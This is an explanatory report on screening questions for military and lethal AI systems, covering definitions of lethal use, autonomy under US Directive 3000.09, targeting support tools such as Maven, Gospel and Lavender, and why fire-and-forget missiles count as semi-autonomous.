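# Screening military and lethal AI systems: degree of autonomy, shutdown by designated personnel, and human oversight

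## What are screening questions for military AI, and who asks them?

A screening question is a short question that an organisation asks before it builds, buys, funds or supplies a system. The organisation uses the answer to decide how closely to examine the system, or whether to refuse it outright. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that may be used in war range from a drone that recognises vehicles in its own camera images to an office program that ranks possible targets for a staff officer. Four questions cover most of what a screener needs to know at the start: whether the system has a military or lethal use, whether it is fully or semi-autonomous, whether designated people can shut it down, and whether human oversight is effective.

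People disagree about the terms used in screening questions for military AI. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The US military wants more autonomous weapons, and on 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

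### The steps of an attack

An attack is a sequence of steps, and software can take over any of them. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a Center for Naval Analyses study for the US Navy, list eleven: search, detection, tracking, identification, cueing, prioritisation, selection, engagement timing, terminal guidance, engagement and battle damage assessment. They add that other schemes would work as well, provided everyone involved uses the same one. For a screen, five steps are enough: find, identify, select, engage and assess. Selecting means determining which target the system will attack, and engaging means applying force to it.

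Suppose an army unit launches a small drone with an explosive charge to look for enemy armoured vehicles along ten kilometres of road. The drone finds a moving shape with its camera. It identifies the shape when its software matches the image to a class it has learned, such as "tank". This vehicle is then selected as the target from the three on the road. The drone engages the target by diving on it and detonating. Afterwards, an observer or a second drone assesses whether the strike destroyed the vehicle and who else it hurt.

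A person may act at each of these points and before the first. The commander chooses the stretch of road, the hours and the kind of target. An operator watching the video can steer the camera, reject the label if the "tank" is a tractor, mark which vehicle to hit, approve the dive, or call off the dive while the radio link lasts. Someone who looks at the wreck can ground the other drones if the software has been labeling tractors as tanks.

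Any of these actions may also be missing. In one setting, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows and hits it. In another, the same drone flies along the road until something matches "tank" and attacks it, so the last human decision is the launch. According to an A News explainer on the Geneva talks about autonomous weapons, the person operating such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. The airframe, warhead and sales brochure can be identical in both settings, so a screener has to ask who performs each step in each operating mode, meaning each division of the work between person and machine.

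### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe these arrangements in terms of a "loop", which is useful shorthand in conversation but too coarse for classifying systems. A person is in the loop when the system cannot attack without that person's action, and on the loop when the system attacks by itself while the person watches and can step in. People are out of the loop when nobody can step in after activation.

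Terms such as "human-on-the-loop" change meaning from one document to the next. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of independent experts appointed by the European Commission, uses the term in its checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), to mean that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor its operation. A drone crew with a video feed but no abort command would arguably meet that definition, although in military usage the same crew is out of the loop.

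Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop the labels for such weapons. His Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, and the new version does not use the phrase "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version did not use it either. Horowitz argues that the loop suggests constant supervision of each shot, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but when more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode in which it engages them by itself. He then imagines a missile with an AI-guided seeker. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the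 missile, and the seeker looks for a target, with nobody able to overrule it after launch. Whether a human is in the loop depends on whether one considers the commander's order or the individual shot.

Horowitz prefers to ask whether human judgement is involved in the use of force. His criticism of the loop labels is sound, but his question is even coarser for sorting systems. On his account, the gun, the missile and a future aircraft that hunts enemy bombers on its own all involve human judgement, because a commander authorised each of them. A buyer therefore can't use his question to decide which of the three needs a closer look. Horowitz also advocates faster adoption and regards the loop language as an obstacle to it.

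The labels also don't specify what the person contributes. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether control over a system just means a human "(mindlessly) pressing a 'fire' button" when the machine prompts them. An operator who does that is in the loop by any of the definitions above. They also ask whether a commander can adjust the degree of autonomy separately for each function, which a single label for the whole system can't indicate.

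### A screen, a risk assessment and a legal review

A screen is a quick, early check that determines whether a system gets ordinary handling, closer examination or refusal. For example, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, includes a flow chart to help officials determine whether a weapon needs senior approval. An autonomous weapon generally needs the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode goes through ordinary procurement, as do certain defensive and non-lethal systems. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that a working group advises the military services on whether a given weapon needs the senior review.

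Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this screen sorts weapons. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the policy, a Pentagon spokesperson said that it had not yet required a senior review of any weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria or officials had waived the review. Stumborg and colleagues wrote in December 2021 that nobody had proposed such a weapon, which supports the first explanation, but they offer no evidence for it. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the policy's significant loopholes, since specified officials may set the review aside "in cases of urgent military need". An organisation that runs its own screen can avoid the same ambiguity by recording every system it screened, where it sent each one and who granted any exception.

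A full risk assessment is longer than a screen and tries to measure risk. The *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024), written for police forces by INTERPOL and UNICRI, a UN crime research institute, shows the usual method. Staff score the likelihood and impact of each harm from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores. A product of 1 to 3 is a low risk, 4 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high, and 15 to 25 extreme. For extreme risks, the guidance calls for urgent action, which may include redesigning or discontinuing the system. The staff report the results to whoever has the authority to respond, and repeat the assessment after any remedy. This method is awkward for weapons because a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) and a very likely but trivial harm (5 × 1) both count as medium risks. A screen can avoid this problem by acting on a fact, such as that one mode of the drone selects its own targets, instead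 of a score.

A legal weapons review is a separate check on whether a new weapon, or a new way of using one, would be lawful. States carry out the review; suppliers can provide evidence but cannot decide the result. A 2026 US memorandum on counter-drone weapons separates the legal review from the technical one. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services are not to repeat a weapons-safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The legal review has its own timetable, generally ten days from receipt of the necessary information.

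Passing a screen therefore does not prove that a system is legal or safe. The *Abbreviated RAI Assessment*, a quick-scan list for responsible AI, warns users not to treat it as an in-depth assessment or as evidence of legal compliance.

### Who asks, and what they can decide

A defence buyer has the most power over the answers. It can refuse a system, restrict it to certain modes, train the operators and write conditions into the contract. Stumborg and colleagues designed their questions for this purpose. A procurement officer can turn "can the operator terminate an engagement?" into a requirement that the operator be able to do so, and then test whether the system meets it. But the buyer also wants the weapon, so it has a reason to answer its own questions generously.

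The weapons maker decides whether the product has an autonomous mode and whether a stop command reaches the part that releases the weapon. It can also decline to bid. It does not choose the targets or the rules for when soldiers open fire, and it learns how the product is used largely from the customer.

A developer of general-purpose AI has less information about the final system. Its model may become one component in a system that another firm assembles and a third party operates, and the developer may not know which weapon the model is used in or what mode the weapon operates in. The developer can refuse a customer, limit permitted uses by contract, or withhold technical help.

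Investors examine a company more than a mission. They can decline to invest or attach conditions, and they have the most leverage before they invest. Research funders screen earliest, when there may be no product to classify, only an algorithm for recognising objects in poor light. They can ask what uses the researchers foresee, and they can refuse the grant or require a new review if the work changes direction. These early screens matter because official ones may start late. Horowitz stresses that the US directive does not regulate research, prototyping or experimentation, and that the first senior review happens only when a weapon is about to enter the acquisition system.

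### The order of the questions

The question about military or lethal use comes first because it is the easiest to answer and removes the most systems from the queue. A "no" holds only for the use the applicant declared, so a new customer or purpose reopens the question.

The next question is how autonomous the system is, because that determines what a shutdown has to achieve. If the drone over the road waits for an operator to mark a vehicle, the operator can prevent an attack by doing nothing. If the drone attacks anything it identifies as a tank, somebody has to stop it over a working link before it dives. The third question, whether designated people can shut the system down, is therefore a much stricter test for the second drone than for the first.

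The screener asks about oversight last because people who cannot stop a system can only watch it, so there is little point in testing their vigilance before knowing what they could do if they noticed a problem. Evidence about oversight also takes the most work to collect, because it concerns how operators behave under pressure as well as how the machine is built.

Screening should continue even when the answer to the autonomy question is reassuring. The US directive exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, which is a defensible way to save senior officials' time. But an operator who approves every target the software proposes may be adding nothing to the decision, and only the oversight question would reveal that.

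### Questions already in print

No published standard appears to contain exactly these four questions in this order, but several instruments include some of them. Besides the European list and the Navy study, these include the US Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit*, a set of questions on responsible AI (RAI) for the department's AI projects, and *Dual Use*, a list of 81 numbered questions for venture investors examining start-ups whose technology has both civilian and military uses. The table lists the questions closest to the four. For the Toolkit, it covers the early "ideation" stage, when screening would take place.

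| Instrument | Military or lethal use | Autonomy | Shutdown | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | Could anyone misuse the system or use it maliciously? | Is it self-learning or autonomous, and which loop label fits? | Is there a "stop button" or safe abort procedure? | Have the overseers had specific training? |
| Department of Defense | What risks arise from uses beyond the original purpose? | What degree of human involvement does the deployed system need? | No direct question at this stage | When do automated decisions need human approval? |
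| Stumborg and colleagues | Can lethal functions stay disabled in peacetime? | Is there a threshold past which a human no longer selects the target? | Can the accountable person disable, redirect or recall the system? | Is control limited to pressing a "fire" button? |
| *Dual Use* | Which end uses and customers does the company exclude? | No separate question | No question | How does the company manage "human-in-the-loop" principles? |

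The European list covers AI in general, and none of its seven headings concerns weapons. (The EU's later AI Act excludes exclusively military systems.) The list's stop-button question is the closest to the shutdown question here, but a firm could truthfully answer yes even if nobody could reach the button in time. The expert group's 2019 version included a follow-up question on whether the procedure aborts the process entirely, aborts it in part or hands control to a human. The 2020 text omits that question, which would give a screener far more information.

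Stumborg and colleagues drew 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and reduced them to 565 questions under 13 headings (the study's cover form gives 559). Most are yes-or-no questions, but a screener cannot simply count the yeses. A yes is good news if the question is whether the operator can terminate an engagement, but a warning if it is whether the system can engage a target that is on no preplanned list without a human's validation. They also chose not to rank the questions, on the ground that their importance depends on the operation, so a screener who wants only four must choose them.

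The investors' list is weakest on the system itself. Only one of its 81 questions mentions a human in the loop, and that question asks how the company "manages" the principle, so a company could give almost any well-worded answer. The question about which customers the company would refuse is more useful, because an investor can later compare the answer with the company's orders.

The European Commission still offers the European list for download, and the web version, Insight Centre's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, was still online in June 2026. The list's availability is weak evidence of how many organisations complete it. Those that do receive a chart of their own ratings and some recommendations, as Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* explains, but no decision.

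The US Toolkit was online in September 2025, but its standing since then is uncertain. It marks some items as gates that a project should address before moving to the next stage, but the Department of Defense's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* describes the whole process as voluntary and without legal or policy authority of its own. The Navy study was advice, not policy, and the investors' list is an undated first version that invites feedback. Of these documents, only Directive 3000.09 is binding, and its criteria apply to the department's own organisations. Horowitz described it as still in force in May 2025.

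## When does an AI system count as having a military or lethal use?

"Military" and "lethal" describe different properties, so a screener gets clearer answers by asking about each separately. A system has a military use if armed forces use it in their work or someone else uses it on their behalf. It has a lethal use if it applies force that can kill people, or if its output helps someone choose a target for such force. These working definitions are for screening and have no legal standing.

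An AI system can be military, lethal, both or neither. An anti-tank missile is both. A program that plans deliveries of fuel and spare parts to army bases is military but, at first sight, not lethal. A camera system that warns police officers that a suspect is holding a gun is lethal but not military, because an officer may shoot after reading the warning. An assistant that drafts letters for an insurance firm is neither. If the screening form had only a single box for "military use", reviewers would delay the delivery planner and approve the police camera system.

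Weapons that attack equipment count as lethal too. Tan describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters as early as the 1990s. Radars often have crews, so such an attack can kill people. An army's driverless truck does not have a lethal use just because it could run someone over. That is an accident risk, and counting it as a lethal use would mean treating a civilian driverless truck the same way.

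### Whose use decides the answer?

Many AI systems are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, find a large overlap between the two, giving the example of software that prepares emergency teams for cyberattacks on key state infrastructure and could do much the same for military infrastructure. Clearview AI built a face-recognition system from pictures collected from the internet and later offered it to Ukraine. According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, the likely uses there include identifying the dead, picking out possible enemy combatants and screening people at checkpoints.

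A screener who asks only whether a product is dual-use will therefore get the answer "yes" very often. A screener learns more by asking what use the maker intends, what use the maker can foresee, and what use occurs. These three tests can give different results for the same product.

| Product | Intended use | Foreseeable use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language model | Writing, coding, answering questions: neither military nor lethal | Summarising intelligence for a military staff: military, possibly lethal | Neither in an insurance office; both inside a military targeting system |
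| Image classifier sold for counting vehicles on roads | Traffic counts: neither | Finding military vehicles in drone video: both | Neither at a roads agency; both in an army unit that looks for targets |
| Navigation module sold for parcel drones | Flying without a satellite signal: neither | Keeping an attack drone on course through jamming: both | Neither on a parcel drone; both on an attack drone |

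Intended use is the easiest to document because the maker has a specification, a brochure and a contract. But it depends entirely on the maker's account, and all three products in the table pass. Tan warns that defence contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A firm that wants to pass a screen has a similar reason to tailor its description.

The foreseeability test covers all three products, but it could cover almost anything, because any maker of spreadsheets can foresee that somebody will keep a list of targets in one. The test works only if the screener asks for a plausible route from the product to the harm, including who would use the product, what it would be connected to, and how much it would have to be modified. The route is short for the navigation module. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian firm, already sells a "Last Mile module" that, as Wood and colleagues report,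 is meant to keep a drone's targeting precise after it has lost its radio link. For language models, the makers' own rules are evidence of what uses they could foresee. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and after that it could hardly call such uses unforeseeable.

Actual use is the most accurate test, but the evidence comes only after the organisation has built or supplied the system, and armed forces often keep it secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, cites press reports that the US military used Claude, a general-purpose language model made by Anthropic, inside a targeting platform during the 2026 war with Iran. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. A screen based only on intended use would have classed Claude as an office assistant.

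It makes sense to base the decision to keep a system in the queue on its foreseeable use, and to reopen the file if its actual use turns out to be different. A research funder with no product to examine can apply only the first two tests. A supplier that maintains the system after the sale may learn enough to apply the third.

### How software can contribute to killing without firing

Decision-support systems help plan an attack before people and weapons carry it out. Suppose an air force staff is looking for weapons stores in a city. One program combines drone video with intercepted phone calls and marks a warehouse. Another ranks the warehouse fourth among sixty sites. A third suggests which bomb to use and estimates the damage to the flats next door. An officer approves the strike and a pilot carries it out. None of these programs could have released the bomb, but without the first one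 the staff might never have looked at the warehouse, and a lower ranking might have delayed the strike until the building was empty.

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort such systems into three overlapping types. Some describe and analyse data, some use patterns in past data to predict how likely an outcome is, and others prescribe a course of action, such as which bomb to use. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, was predictive. It reportedly processed phone records from Pakistan and gave people scores, with high scores for suspected couriers of terrorist groups. These scores reportedly informed drone strikes, although they were probably only one input among several.

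Screening should cover systems that only provide information as well as those that recommend actions, because a map that wrongly shows a building as empty can lead to the same deaths as a bad recommendation to bomb it. Wood and colleagues write that a system that analyses intelligence and a system that nominates targets can make identical errors, though their outputs carry different weight. They still regard the nominating systems as more dangerous, because these let people hand over the decision about who might die. A product's name is also a poor guide to its use. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting, so "intelligence software" may well be targeting software.

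The fuel planner is harder to classify. It doesn't identify whom to attack, but Nadibaidze and colleagues point to a "cascading effect", in which decisions about transport and supplies later shape decisions about force. For example, the timing of a fuel delivery can affect when an army is able to attack.

### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The best-known decision-support systems for targeting are American and Israeli. Public information about them comes from officials, suppliers and journalists' sources, and Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that they could not independently verify these accounts.

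The software company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, a data platform, to the US military. According to heise online's *Palantir*, the system grew out of a project begun in 2017 to analyse drone and reconnaissance images automatically. It now takes in satellite images, drone video, infrared data and location tags, among other sources. It produces a map on which, in one description, yellow boxes mark possible targets such as ships or military bases, and blue boxes mark areas that forces should not strike. A US Central Command official said the military had relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. She added that the system only found potential targets and that people double-checked its recommendations.

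CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that two years later, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. The number of targets a force can hit in a day also depends on its aircraft and munitions, so the figure is better evidence that Maven is part of the attack process than of how much speed it added.

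Gospel, which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has used in Gaza, recommends buildings and other structures to strike. It reportedly uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data, including data on how individuals and large groups move and behave. The IDF says that intelligence researchers receive the recommendations, and that operational and legal teams then examine them.

According to Wood and colleagues, who rely mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The score, reported to run from 1 to 100, is based on patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address. The people with the highest scores become candidates for attack. Another system, Where's Daddy, reportedly combines lists from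 such tools with phone location data to show when a listed person has come home. A screener who examined Where's Daddy without the systems that supply its lists would see only a location service.

The IDF disputes much of this. In June 2024 it described Gospel and Lavender as "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that human analysts always identify the targets. How carefully people checked the recommendations is also disputed. But even on the IDF's account, the output goes to people who are choosing targets, so the two sides differ little on whether the systems have a lethal use.

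These systems may also change the number of attacks. The IDF reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. An Israeli colonel told The Jerusalem Post that AI had for the first time let the IDF assemble new targets faster than it attacked them. If a shortage of known targets had limited the air force's strikes, software that removed the shortage would lead to more strikes even with the same planes and bombs. The colonel's remark fits that explanation but does not prove it, because political decisions also affect the pace of a war.

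Officials and suppliers usually answer the question of lethal use by saying who makes the decision. Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions. A Pentagon official said in June 2026 that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Both statements can be true of a system that has a lethal use. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls Maven "a non-lethal application with lethal implications", which describes the mechanism accurately but would lead a screening form to wrongly class Maven as non-lethal.

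### Two proposals to look beyond the weapon

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argue that people who look only for "lethal autonomous weapons" will overlook risky systems. They note that states usually classify weapons by munition, means of delivery or purpose. Autonomy is instead a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon, so "autonomous weapons" are not a class in the way that chemical weapons are. Autonomy also does not show whether a system is a problem. Face recognition that picks out human targets worries many more people than a robot that plans its own path, and anti-personnel mines are objectionable without any AI. A decision-support system may not count as an autonomous weapon because people remain in charge, but its use may still lead to many more civilian deaths.

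Their remedy is to assess each capability separately. A public international database would describe each capability, its purpose, the programming techniques it uses and its known risks. Each system's developer would keep a longer, mostly confidential record with eleven headings, covering every stage from research to deployment. In their worked example, on face recognition, they ask whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, and exactly what a recognition rate of 96 percent means. The record would also cover how capabilities interact. Face recognition and navigation may each look harmless, but a drone with both could be used to hunt a terrorist or to help a dictator terrorise citizens.

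The criticism of the label is convincing, and Gospel and Lavender illustrate it well. The database is only a proposal, and its eleven headings for every capability are far too many for a first screen. A screener can use the first two, a description of the capability and a list of its uses, and leave the rest to a full risk assessment.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* addresses the same gap in US policy. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. CSIS points out that the directive's test is whether a system can select and engage targets without further human action, and that the system need not be a drone or a missile. Software that collects sensor data, assigns targets and sends out drones could meet this test. CSIS would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further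 intervention by a human operator", whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one.

Ukraine's Delta is an example of the software CSIS describes. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers, and now combines data from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors for an army with around 400 types of drone. CSIS expects such software to eventually take over choosing targets. Tan sees a similar problem with AI agents that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, because it is unclear where they would fit in the Pentagon's definitions. The problem is becoming practical, as the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, according to NDTV.

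CSIS's definition covers only software that can both select and engage targets without a person. Gospel and Lavender would fall outside it on the IDF's account, and so would Maven as long as a person approves each target. This definition misses the systems that worry Conn and her co-authors. But CSIS also writes that the change would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That much wider rule has no obvious limit and, read broadly, covers the fuel planner.

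### The case against a wide definition

A definition that covers every system that indirectly helps an army fight will include ordinary software. Wood and colleagues describe armed forces using AI to predict when an engine needs repair, plan refuelling flights and speed up office work. All of these uses make an army better at fighting. If each such program counted as a weapon system, the senior officials who review autonomous weapons would also have to review engine maintenance software. They would have less time for each case and would get used to approving. Companies could also come to treat the label as a formality, because it would apply even to their accounting software.

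Wood and colleagues compare AI to electricity, which makes many different things possible, and argue that people should judge specific systems and uses because an objection to one often does not apply to another. For example, a face-recognition system may misidentify members of an ethnic group, but that objection has little force against a program that transcribes radio traffic, which may instead misunderstand a local dialect. Nadibaidze and colleagues worry about decision-support systems, but they also say that such systems are not inherently weapons, because many have no connection that would turn their output into physical action.

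This objection rules out the widest rule, but a screen can still use an intermediate one that counts software as lethal when it identifies, ranks or locates a target, recommends a weapon for one, or can command a weapon. This rule covers Maven, Gospel, Lavender and the police camera. Engine maintenance and the fuel planner are still recorded as military but non-lethal, and get a lighter check. The rule does not require the system to be a "weapon", so a screener need not wait for the Pentagon to settle its definitions.

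Some cases remain uncertain. Primer, a US company, sells software that translates intercepted radio traffic and summarizes it in a few bullet points about places, people and weapons. Military staff could use the summary to understand a battle or to find the next target to shell. The software is identical in both cases, so the screener has to find out how the staff use the summary.

### Questions for the screener

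Does the output enter target nomination, the step at which somebody proposes a person or place for attack? The best evidence is a sample output and an account of who receives it and what they do next. A diagram of data connections is not enough, because an analyst can copy a name from one screen to a target list on another. A company that doesn't know where its outputs go can't support an answer of "no". Bisconte De Saint Julien's guide for investors, *AI in the Kill Chain*, suggests asking a company whether it limits the use of its AI in targeting, how it enforces those limits, and whether it can reconstruct how the system arrived at a specific output.

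To find out whether a system can command a weapon, the screener should ask for a list of every system that receives its messages and what happens on receipt. Kropyva, an application that Ukrainian volunteers developed in 2014, sends the coordinates that a scout enters on a tablet straight to the nearest artillery battery, whose crew can then fire. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the software behind Maven can go further and complete the link from the sensor to the weapon once a person has approved a target. Experts have described some Ukrainian artillery programs as traditional software, but whether the software contains AI may not matter, since a shell sent to the wrong coordinates does the same damage.

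A useful description of a system's users names units and their tasks. "The government" or "a defence customer" is too vague, because a ministry's payroll office and its targeting staff belong to the same customer. The description should include allies, contractors and anyone who can buy through a reseller. If the product succeeds, the list of users may grow quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the US military was using Maven in every one of its combatant commands by March 2026. NATO's operational command had it as well.

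An update or integration can change whether a system counts as having a military or lethal use. Delta and Maven both began as tools for viewing a battlefield and later gained other functions. In June 2025 Maven gained a direct connection to the US Army's system for planning helicopter and aircraft missions, according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Someone screening the planning system a year earlier would have had no reason to mention targets. Conn and colleagues want developers to update their records whenever the intended use changes, but a new connection can change the screening result even if the stated purpose stays the same. The screener should therefore record which version, connections and users the result covers, and require a new screen when any of them changes.

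For example, the first version of the fuel planner identifies no targets, issues no commands and serves a supply office, so it counts as military but non-lethal. A later update adds artillery shells to the goods it tracks. The army then connects it to a fire-control program, and it begins to recommend which battery should fire at a given target, based on which has shells to spare. The planner now needs a new screening because it recommends weapons for targets, even though its maker may still sell it as logistics software.

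## What separates a fully autonomous system from a semi-autonomous one?

Once a screener knows that a system has a lethal use, the next step is to find out who or what chooses the particular target. The system is semi-autonomous if a person chooses it, and fully autonomous if the system does so after someone has switched it on. Other kinds of independence do not affect the classification. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is still semi-autonomous if it attacks only the vehicle an operator marked. A gun bolted to a ship's deck is fully autonomous if it picks out incoming missiles and fires at them.

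The US definitions in Directive 3000.09 are the usual reference. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* describes the basic definition as flawed but arguably the natural starting point. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and requires annual reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No revised text appears to have come out by early October, so the January 2023 wording is still the one to use. Because the wording may soon change, a screener should record which version a classification relies on.

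### The US definition of an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...".

The words "once activated" mean that only human actions after activation count. Before launch, a commander may have chosen the road, the hours and the type of vehicle to attack, but those choices don't make the weapon semi-autonomous, even though Horowitz would count a careful order as human judgement.

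The word "can" means that the distinction depends on what a system is able to do. A gun that can find and shoot at targets alone is autonomous even if its crew fires it by hand 364 days a year.

"Select and engage" requires both, which excludes a missile that steers itself to a target that a pilot picked, as well as targeting software that leaves the firing to a crew. (A House committee's draft defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.)

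The 2012 version used the phrase "a human operator", as Gubrud (2015) quotes it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, while the 2023 version has only "an operator". The change makes no practical difference so far, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. But if a future revision let software count as an operator, one program could supervise another and the weapon would no longer be classified as autonomous. The glossary entry for "operator" is therefore the first thing to check in a new version.

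The definition does not mention AI, and the decades-old Phalanx gun meets it in automatic mode. A supplier who says only that "the product contains no machine learning" therefore hasn't answered whether the product is autonomous. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS noted that a May 2021 Pentagon memorandum had used the phrase "AI-enabled autonomous systems", which the directive did not define.

Gubrud, otherwise a critic of the directive, finds this definition "actually quite helpful" because it avoids arguments about free will and moral autonomy. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2011 definition invited such arguments. According to Air University, it required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University objects that this seems to demand something close to self-awareness, which no state would be likely to want in a weapon. Software that works from a broad written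 goal is no longer unusual, but people could argue for years about whether it "understands" the goal. Under the UK definition, a drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank would not count as autonomous, because it does not understand intent.

The US text also has a weak spot in the word "select". The glossary defines target selection as the "identification" of a target or a specific group of targets for engagement, yet a semi-autonomous weapon may also do the task of "identifying potential targets" by itself. The difference lies in the words "for engagement". A drone that labels a shape "tank" has identified a potential target. If the drone then dives because the label's confidence score passed 90 percent, the same calculation has also selected the target. A screener who asks only whether the software "identifies" targets will get a yes for both kinds of drone, so it is more useful to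 ask what the drone does when the confidence score is high.

The directive also explicitly excludes some things, including mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Excluding mines is odd, because an armed mine explodes under whoever steps on it, and nobody has chosen that person. The exclusion may make sense for a department that has other rules for mines, but an organisation that uses the definition for its own screen doesn't have to adopt the exclusions.

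### Why a supervised weapon is still autonomous

The directive has a separate term, "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", for an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, including when the weapon malfunctions. The directive's general definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes these systems, so they are not an intermediate category between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

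Semi-autonomous and operator-supervised systems behave differently when the operator does nothing. Suppose a soldier watching the screen of an air-defence gun is distracted or cannot decide. A semi-autonomous gun does not fire, because nobody has given it a target, but an operator-supervised gun does. An attentive soldier can prevent a wrong attack by the supervised gun, but the gun can attack without the soldier's attention.

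Supervision is still worth having. The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from its senior review, provided that they attack equipment and not people. That exemption is a judgement about risk and leaves the weapons in the autonomous category, so a supplier that cites it as proof that its product isn't autonomous is mistaken.

Official statements blur the same line. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines autonomous weapons by the absence of further human intervention and allows the department to approve them. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 draws the line differently. NDTV reports that it describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates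 actions" and says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". Human initiation is a poor screening test, because an operator who launches a drone to hunt along a road has initiated everything it does afterwards without choosing a single target.

### Why a fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself during the last seconds, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets.

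The directive puts "fire and forget" missiles in this category, along with missiles that lock on only after launch. This looks strange at first because nobody can correct such a missile in flight, and its seeker, the sensor in the nose, finally locks on to an object that no person is looking at.

Suppose a crew fires an anti-ship missile at an enemy frigate 60 kilometres away. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile takes four minutes to get there, and in that time a frigate sailing at 25 knots moves about three kilometres. The missile flies to where the crew expects the frigate to be and turns on its seeker, which searches a limited patch of sea that the directive calls the "acquisition basket". If the frigate is the only ship in the patch, the seeker finds the target the crew chose, even though nobody controlled the missile during those four minutes. If a ferry has sailed into the patch,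 the missile may hit the ferry.

Whether the missile counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on how it is used. The directive relies on "tactics, techniques, and procedures", meaning how crews plan and time the shot, to make it as likely as possible that the basket contains only what the operator selected. If a crew fired the same missile into a busy strait because a frigate might be there, the missile would be choosing its own target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* applies the same reasoning to loitering munitions, which fly over an area before they strike. A loitering munition does not count as autonomous if it only waits for a good moment to hit a target that a person has already designated.

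This reasoning is sound for a single ship on an open sea, but the directive sets no minimum probability. Crews could follow the best available procedure and still send the missile into a basket with three similar ships, where the chance of hitting the right one might be one in three. The missile would arguably still count as semi-autonomous, because the crew had "maximised" the probability. A screener can close this gap by asking for the size of the basket, how many similar objects are likely to be in it, and how much time usually passes between the operator's last look at the target and when the seeker starts searching.

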